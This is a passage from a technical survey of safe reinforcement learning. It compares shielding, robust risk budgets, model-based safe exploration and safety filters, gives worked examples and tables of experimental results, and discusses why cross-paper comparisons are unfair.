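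At first there are no counts, so almost every action seems too risky and the shield mostly uses the second rule. After that, caution can prevent learning. An action's worst-case risk is high if the data show it to be dangerous, but also if the agent has hardly tried it. If the shield blocks a hardly tried action, that action's range never narrows, so it stays blocked even if it is harmless. The agent therefore picks from all actions, including the blocked ones, on a random 5% of steps. The shield doesn't protect the agent on these steps, and with episodes of 20 steps, as in one of the tests, about 64% of episodes contain at least one of them.

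Each version ran 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities.

The adaptive shield also made some of the final policies much safer. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it could slip. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, despite a penalty for violations, but with the adaptive shield it was never unsafe. In another environment, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. The adaptive shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%, but it also reduced the reward from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, so not knowing them reduced the reward by more than half.

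The robust version was not always the safer one. In a test where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found a mediocre route early and gathered most of its data there. The ranges along that route narrowed, so it looked safer than less explored alternatives, and later shields kept the agent on it.

The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked and how often it was updated. In the two-road test, the agent still chose the dangerous road when the shield looked 75 steps ahead, but switched to the safe one at 100. In a test where an ant had to get past a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. Near the gravity well, the same change lowered the share from 3.9% to zero, although the agent then earned a negative reward. In three environments,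 rewards dropped after the first update and recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield.

The default method for computing ranges in these tests has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality has this guarantee, but it needs more data, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

### Gathering data first

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a guarantee by estimating the ranges before the agent starts learning. They build on the risk budgets from the 2025 method for known probabilities. The agent again divides its budget $q$ among the possible next states, but its division now has to be affordable under the worst probabilities in the ranges:

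$$\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \;\le\; q$$

Suppose the agent's probability of crashing must not exceed 0.2, and it knows only that an action leads to a crash with probability 0.1 to 0.3 and is otherwise harmless. The agent has to assume the worst case of 0.3, so it can't take this action with certainty. It can take it with probability two thirds if it has a riskless alternative for the remaining third, since two thirds of 0.3 is 0.2.

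If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that follows these rules keeps the total risk of an episode within the limit. As the ranges narrow, the best reward possible under the shield approaches the best any safe policy could achieve if the probabilities were known.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator. They computed ranges that were all correct with 95% confidence, then built the shield before training the agent. They tested it on a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, each in two versions. With few samples, the robust shields reduced the agent's reward somewhat but met the required safety level. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet that level with small and moderate samples, although their agents earned good rewards. In a slippery version of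 Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the required safety level.

These results support the theorem, but they are weak evidence about small risks because each safety estimate used 15 episodes and each experiment had three training runs.

Counting observed outcomes also can't show that an unseen outcome is impossible. If the designer doesn't know the transition graph, the method needs a lower limit on the probability of every possible outcome. If that limit is 0.01, it takes 459 samples to bring the chance of missing a particular outcome below 1%. If the limit is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million samples.

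In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a policy from recorded data alone, without any interaction with the environment before its final use. They start from an existing method that keeps the baseline policy's behaviour for actions that are rare in the recordings and improves it elsewhere. Keeping that behaviour is a problem if the baseline is unsafe. They therefore build an interval MDP from the recordings and remove every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. They split the baseline's probability for each removed action equally among the remaining actions, then look for improvements among these.

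Shielding can help even with very little data, because the designer supplies the transition graph and a list of unsafe states. After three samples, Hoeffding's margin of error for a transition probability is about 0.71 at 90% confidence, which rules out hardly any values, so the shield relies mostly on the graph. In *Frozen Lake*, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 10 of 1,000 shielded runs had a higher average reward than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to perform about equally well.

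Like other thresholds that ignore past risk, this one doesn't limit the total risk of an episode. The baseline policy also had no protection while it produced the recordings. It acted at random half the time in three of the four tests, and 95% of the time in the fourth, where it steered a boat near a waterfall.

Only the adaptive shield protects the agent while it gathers the data for the model:

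| Method | Source of the data | Protection while gathering data | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shield | the agent's own training | the current shield, except on random steps | latest shield, without a guarantee by default |
| Robust risk budgets | simulator | none | total risk within the limit, with 95% confidence |
| Offline shield | recordings of a baseline policy | none | each decision within the threshold, with 90% confidence |

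The lack of protection in the second row does no harm if the samples come from a simulator, but the guarantee then applies to the real machine only if the simulator's probabilities are correct. Sampling from the machine itself would avoid this problem, but it would require trying every action in every state without a shield.

### Unknown equations of motion

A machine with continuous states has too many transitions for a table of ranges, so the uncertainty is expressed in terms of its equations of motion. Berkenkamp and co-authors developed an influential approach in 2017 that uses a Gaussian process and a Lyapunov function $V$ in the control-theory sense. For each state and action, the Gaussian process predicts the next state with a margin of error. The agent may operate in the region where $V(s) \le k$ if, from every state in that region, the highest plausible value of $V$ at the next step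 is below its current value.

Suppose $V$ is 4 in some state and the model predicts 3.2 for the next state. With a margin of error of 1, the next value could be 4.2, so the state fails the test. If more data reduce the margin to 0.5, the highest plausible value is 3.7 and the state passes. When enough states pass, the designer can raise $k$ and let the agent explore a larger region. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) explain in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that the data improve the model and the policy while the safe region grows. But somebody has to supply the Lyapunov function $V$, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider hard to construct in practice.

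Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a Lyapunov function and limit the expected cost of each episode. Ideally, the agent would use only policies that meet the limit under every set of equations consistent with the data. There are infinitely many of these, so the program draws $M$ random candidates $f^1, \dots, f^M$ from a Gaussian process and requires

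$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \;\le\; \xi - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m$$

where $J_c(\pi, f^m)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if candidate $f^m$ is true, and $\xi$ is the limit. The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true equations and the closest candidate. After each episode, the program adjusts the candidates wherever they fall outside the confidence range of the updated model.

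The method also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the cost test and visit enough uncertain states. If the most rewarding safe policy already visits enough uncertain states, the agent doesn't explore beyond it. Once no safe policy visits enough uncertain states, the algorithm stops, because the model is then accurate for all safe policies.

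Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training meets the cost limit and learning ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The proof requires an initial model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound.

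The theorem also requires at least one candidate to be close to the true equations everywhere, which can take a very large number of candidates. For a machine with four state variables and an error bound of 3 (in the mathematical norm used in the proof), each candidate's chance of being close enough is, by the formula, at most $e^{-18}$, so $M$ would have to be about 200 million for 95% confidence. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 candidates, which would give that confidence only if each had a nearly 10% chance of being close enough. The researchers acknowledge that the required number can be large but report that far fewer suffice in practice.

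In simulation, the agent had to swing up a pendulum and, in a separate task, a pole on a cart. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five runs of each task. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks, so testing several candidates was useful even with fewer than the theorem requires.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind some tyres. The agent made 60 decisions per second. Because the car's controls and position measurements were delayed, the agent received the last five measurements instead of only the latest. They modelled the car with a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, and built the initial model from recorded drives with the real car. Over three training runs, the car earned more reward than it did with its starting policy and stayed within the cost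 limit. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs.

The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car may have touched a tyre without exceeding the limit. The theorem covers Gaussian processes, not this neural version, and whether the recorded drives were safe is a separate question.

### How the safe region and the model limit each other

An agent that learns its own model can gather data only where the model already shows that it is safe, and showing this requires relevant data. Yang and colleagues study how far exploration can get under this restriction. For each state and action, their uncertain model gives a set of possible next states that must include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state appears with at least one action. The largest such zone consists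 of the winning region and its permitted actions, computed from the uncertain model.

The algorithm repeatedly computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then has the agent try every state-action pair in that zone. Because the environment is deterministic, one try of each pair is enough to replace its set of possible next states with the true one.

These observations also narrow the sets outside the zone, because the researchers assume that the motion is smooth, meaning that the next states of two pairs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the pairs. For example, suppose one pair leads to position 10 and $L$ is 1.73. A pair at a distance of 1 must then lead somewhere between 8.27 and 11.73. If positions are whole numbers, the algorithm can rule out 8 and 12. With fewer possible next states, more pairs may qualify for the zone in the next round.

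Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows. Once both stop changing, exploration has reached an equilibrium, and the agent can't safely learn more without further assumptions. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it can rule out possible next states outside it, which agrees with the argument about the two buildings.

Their tests had no violations, but the size of the final zone depended heavily on $L$. In the simplest one, the agent controlled an object's velocity by accelerating it, and the true value of $L$ was 1.73:

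| Assumed $L$ | Rounds | Share of the largest safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The sudden drop at 2.00 probably comes from the whole-number grid. With $L = 2$, positions 8 and 12 in the example stay on the list, and the algorithm learns much less from each observation.

The initial knowledge also mattered. The model was exact in a small area around the resting state, and shrinking this area reduced the result from 100% to 0.44%. By contrast, increasing the radius of the uncertain sets elsewhere fivefold only raised the number of rounds from 8 to 11. In a pendulum test, the algorithm found 52% of the largest safe zone. This may be all that the agent could safely explore, or the algorithm may have kept too many possible next states. Finding every state it could rule out is as hard as the clique problem, which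 nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so the researchers used an approximation.

If $L$ is too small, the algorithm may rule out the true next state, and the safety proof fails. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is reasonably large, without going below the true value. Two observations can prove that $L$ is too small if they differ by more than it allows. But no finite number can prove that it is large enough, so the designer can't tell from observations when to stop lowering it. If the cart has driven only on dry floor, its data will suggest a small $L$, and its braking may change far more abruptly at the edge of a puddle than this value allows.

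### States that the agent cannot observe

Even with a correct model, the agent may be unable to determine which state it is in. Suppose the cart's sensor can't distinguish five free cells from six. At speed 3, the cart must brake at $(5,3)$ but could either brake or hold its speed at $(6,3)$. Since it could be in either state, it has to brake.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields for agents that can't fully observe their state. The shield tracks the set of all states that fit the agent's observations so far. An action is safe if it can lead only to sets from which the agent can still avoid every violation. A set can be unsafe even if every state in it is safe by itself. For example, suppose the agent must go left or right, and left is fatal in one state while right is fatal in the other. Each state has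 a safe action, but an agent that can't tell the states apart has none. Computing the shield requires the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. The main difficulty is the number of sets, which can reach $2^n - 1$ for $n$ states.

This kind of shield could also handle a wet floor that the cart can't see. While the floor might be wet, a cart at speed 3 must start braking with at least nine free cells ahead. If its speed falls on the first braking step, the floor must be dry, and the ordinary braking distance applies from then on. The cart can find out about the floor without risking a crash, but only because the designer included wet floors in the model.

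## How do the approaches compare on the same tasks?

The methods can't be ranked by violation counts from separate papers, because each paper used different tasks, limits and comparison methods. A few studies have compared learners with model-based protection to learners with only a cost limit or no protection on the same tasks.

### Three ways to correct an unsafe action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of protection: masking, projection and replacement. Masking is a pre-shield, while the other two are post-shields. Projection executes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, and replacement executes some other safe action, which was chosen at random in the main tests.

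Krasowski and colleagues tested the three kinds of protection with five learning algorithms and ran each configuration ten times. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to keep a simulated drone hovering despite random disturbances of limited size. All three kinds of protection used the same equations of motion and the same precomputed set of safe states, so any difference in results came from how they corrected actions.

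The protected agents had no violations, while the unprotected ones had them on both tasks, even after their policies had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and had to intervene much less often than the other two. Projection moves an action only just inside the permitted range, which often leaves the agent with few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors could also make the projection problem unsolvable, so the method needed a fallback.

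In these tests, post-shielded agents did best when they credited the reward to the action they had proposed and subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the shield intervened. They then earned more than the average unprotected agent. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO, which assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. A random substitute is often an action that the policy would hardly ever choose. The recommendation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the executed action therefore does not suit every algorithm.

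### A rough model against no model

*safe-control-gym* (2021) is a collection of simulated control tasks, published with test results for several kinds of controller. In one task, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without breaking set limits. Two controllers started with equations of motion whose parameters were 150% too high. One, GP-MPC, plans several steps ahead, corrects the equations with a Gaussian process, and keeps a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The other is a barrier filter with a neural network that learns the effect of errors in the equations.

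The comparison methods were ordinary PPO and PPO with a safety layer, which is a network that learns from data how actions affect the limits. This network is trained before the main training and doesn't need equations.

GP-MPC and the barrier filter needed far less training data than PPO with the safety layer to reduce the time they spent violating constraints. After training, all three were about equally safe, while ordinary PPO was less safe than the two methods with a model. The model therefore helped most early in training, when exploration is most dangerous.

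The difference in control accuracy was also large. Before any learning, GP-MPC performed as well as the ordinary learners did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. *safe-control-gym* attributes this largely to the model GP-MPC started with.

An inaccurate model is dangerous if the controller doesn't allow for its errors. In *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a predictive controller with an inaccurate model quickly steered a drone outside its permitted area. GP-MPC started with the same kind of model but kept the drone inside by leaving a margin proportional to the model's uncertainty. The same article tested two learners that accounted for the limits without planning from a model. They performed equally well after training and had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO, although one required careful tuning.

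### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent can ignore safety completely during training and still end up with the best safe policy, provided that a suitable filter corrects its actions. The filter is a post-shield, and the theorem has four main premises:

1. Every training episode starts in the winning region.
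2. The environment and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
3. The filter is perfect, which means that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action.
4. The same filter stays in place after training.

Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that the safety game permits in state $s$, and $\phi(s,a)$ the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$. For any estimate $V$ of future reward,

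$$\max_{a \in A}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big] \;=\; \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,b\big]\Big]$$

The left side is the best result an agent can achieve behind the filter. The right side is the best result for an agent that knows the safety rule and chooses only among safe actions. They are equal because the filter can execute every safe action and no others. The optimal values of both problems therefore satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum behind the filter is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

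In an environment with finitely many states, this follows from two earlier results. The shield from the safety game is the most permissive one, and a learner behind a fixed shield converges to the best policy the shield allows. Oh and colleagues extend the result to continuous states and actions.

If the filter is too cautious, it also blocks some safe actions, so the maximum on the left may be lower. For example, the cart's barrier filter with $\alpha = 0.5$ always stops the cart at least one cell from the wall. If a delivery at the wall earns 10 and a delivery one cell away earns 8, the agent earns 2 less on every trip, however long it trains. Blocking safe actions leaves the maximum unchanged only if some optimal safe policy never uses them.

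The theorem compares the filtered agent only with other safe policies. If the brakes can fail at any step, the cart's only safe policy is to stay parked, so the filtered agent matches that policy and earns no reward. The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes. An algorithm's convergence carries over only if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold with the filter in place, according to the proof in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

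### Filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, a simulated car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall.

They trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that reuses old data, behind two filters. Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned in the simulator to avoid danger. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. The rollout-based filter was essentially Bastani's model predictive shield with a learned backup policy. It simulated up to 100 steps ahead and required that the car could stop safely.

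The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost within a limit.

| Method | Violations in training | Reward in Goal | Reward in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none in five runs per task | about the same as SAC alone | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | about the same as SAC alone | about the same as SAC alone |
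| SAC alone | most in Circle | matched by both filters | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most in Goal | much lower at first, equal after longer training | very low at first, then about the same as SAC alone |

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based filter made mistakes, and the rollout-based filter blocked any action after which its own fallback policy couldn't stop the car, even if another policy could have. The results therefore don't test the theorem directly, but they show that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough for good performance.

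### Does protection speed up learning?

In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others. High rewards require driving fast near the wall, so an agent without protection wastes many attempts on crashes. In the Goal task, the direct route was often clear, and the filter affected learning speed less. Krasowski and colleagues also found that protected agents earned more reward early in training and converged about as fast as unprotected ones, or faster.

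In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers for a small Crazyflie drone with PPO. Their filter used approximate equations of motion and a bound on their errors. They report that filtering during training eliminated violations and greatly reduced the data the controllers needed. In a test on a real drone, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on. Such controllers can keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps stopping them, which makes the motion jerky. Shielding only after training also gave worse results in the cruise control tests of Brorholt and colleagues.

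Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by also subtracting from the reward a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. According to the theorem of Oh and colleagues, a perfect filter makes such penalties unnecessary in the long run. But training is finite, and penalties helped both in this study and in the tests by Krasowski and colleagues.

Protection can also slow learning, as it did in the lava worlds of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unprotected agent may learn more about its environment because it also tries unsafe actions. Protection seems to save time mainly when an unprotected agent would fail often and learn little from each failure.

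### One shield with different amounts of knowledge

*RECREG* comes closest to measuring how much an environment model helps. Its shield, which relies on a backup policy, has three versions. The first uses the true transition probabilities, the second estimates them by counting, and the third learns the risk of each action without a model. The paper also tests CPO and two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag.

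The table shows results from two environments. Bridge Crossing is a slippery grid with 400 cells, where the agent must avoid lava in at least 95% of episodes. Mini Pacman has 8,124 states, and the agent must avoid the ghost in at least 99% of episodes. Each entry gives the average reward, which is at most 1, followed by the share of safe episodes. (The paper doesn't label the mode of the third version in its results, but it appears to be the model-free one.)

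| Method | Transition probabilities | Bridge Crossing | Mini Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery shield | given | 1.000 / 100% | 0.995 / 99.7% |
| Risk budgets (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | given | 0.933 / 97.8% | 0.966 / 99.3% |
| Recovery shield | estimated | 0.997 / 99.8% | 0.063 / 98.4% |
| Recovery shield | no model | 0.998 / 99.8% | 0.912 / 89.4% |
| CPO | no model | 0 / 98.2% | 0.485 / 97.3% |
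| PPO-Lag | no model | 0 / 95.9% | 0.978 / 89.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | no model | 0 / 93.9% | 0.981 / 89.4% |

In Bridge Crossing, the amount of prior knowledge hardly affected the recovery shield, while the three constrained learners earned no reward. In Mini Pacman, prior knowledge made a large difference. With the true probabilities, the agent was safe enough and almost always got the food. With estimated probabilities, it was nearly safe enough but hardly ever got the food. Without a model, it usually got the food, but the ghost caught it in about one episode in ten.

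The constrained learners earned more reward in another grid world with a 95% safety requirement. All three earned the full reward and were safe in about 97% of episodes. Agents using the recovery shield were safer than required, but earned a reward of only 0.911 without a model and 0.706 with an estimated one.

These figures are weak evidence about exploration because they cover only the last 100 training episodes of each run and leave out the early ones, when a learner without a model is most dangerous. The results with given probabilities come from separate experiments, so other settings may also have differed.

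Estimating the model took the most computing time during training. In Mini Pacman, the version with given probabilities and the version without a model both ran at about 2,600 steps per second. The version with estimated probabilities ran at about 250 steps per second when it calculated risks exactly, and at 27 when it estimated them from 10,000 simulated paths. The version with given probabilities does its main safety calculation before training, so these speeds don't include that time.

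### Different protection for the same learner

*RECREG* also tests agents that learn from images with DreamerV3, an algorithm that builds its own model of the environment and practises in it. None of them had a model at the start, so the main difference between them was the type of protection. In three Safety Gym tasks, each agent steered a vehicle to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The entries give the reward, followed by the violation rate:

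| Task | No protection | Lagrangian penalty | Earlier shield (AMBS) | Recovery shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 / 5.6% | 19.1 / 1.1% | 16.7 / 0.4% | 17.3 / 0.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 / 18.8% | 12.7 / 3.4% | 6.4 / 1.3% | 7.9 / 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 / 8.4% | 11.2 / 4.4% | 7.3 / 0.6% | 7.6 / 0.4% |

The shields prevented the most violations but reduced reward the most. These shields were imperfect, and the unprotected agent could earn reward by taking unsafe routes, so the lower reward doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues.

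In *Seaquest*, by contrast, the agent with the recovery shield scored 3,140 and the unprotected agent scored 2,440. The safety rule required the agent to monitor the submarine's oxygen, avoid enemies and surface only with a diver on board, which is also how to play the game well. Shielding roughly doubled the training time.

### What makes the comparisons unfair

The most obvious problem with these comparisons is that often only one side has a model. They leave out the work of building that model, which a constrained learner could also use. For example, the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues needs a simulator of the car. A designer with an accurate simulator could train CPO there, where crashes do no damage, and put only the finished policy in the real car. The tests instead counted CPO's simulated crashes as real ones.

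Training budgets can be misleading too. Oh and colleagues compared violations after 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task. According to the extended version of their paper, the fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, and the violation counts exclude any failures during that training. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. The conference version states that all methods had networks of the same size, but the extended version lists 256 units per layer for SAC and 64 for CPO. Comparing SAC with and without a filter is therefore more informative than comparing either with CPO.

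Studies also measure violations differently. *safe-control-gym* reports the share of time in violation, Oh and colleagues count violations in episodes that end at the first one, and *RECREG* mostly reports the share of safe episodes. Suppose an agent always enters a forbidden area at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode and stays there for 50 steps. Over 100,000 steps, it spends 5% of its time in violation. If each episode instead ends at the first violation, the same agent spends 0.5% of its time in violation, but the number of failed episodes rises from 100 to 500.

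The safety requirements may differ as well. In the Safety Gym tests, the recovery shield allowed a 1% risk at each decision, while the Lagrangian method had a cost limit of 1. Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other, so a difference in violations may partly reflect the limits the designers chose.

None of these studies isolates the benefit of having a model. To do that, a study would need to test the same learner with the same protection but different amounts of prior knowledge, and count violations from the first step, including any during data collection. *RECREG* varies the prior knowledge but reports safety only for late episodes. The 2026 tests of adaptive shields counted violations during training and compared the use of estimated probabilities with the use of true ones, but the designer supplied the transition graph in both cases.
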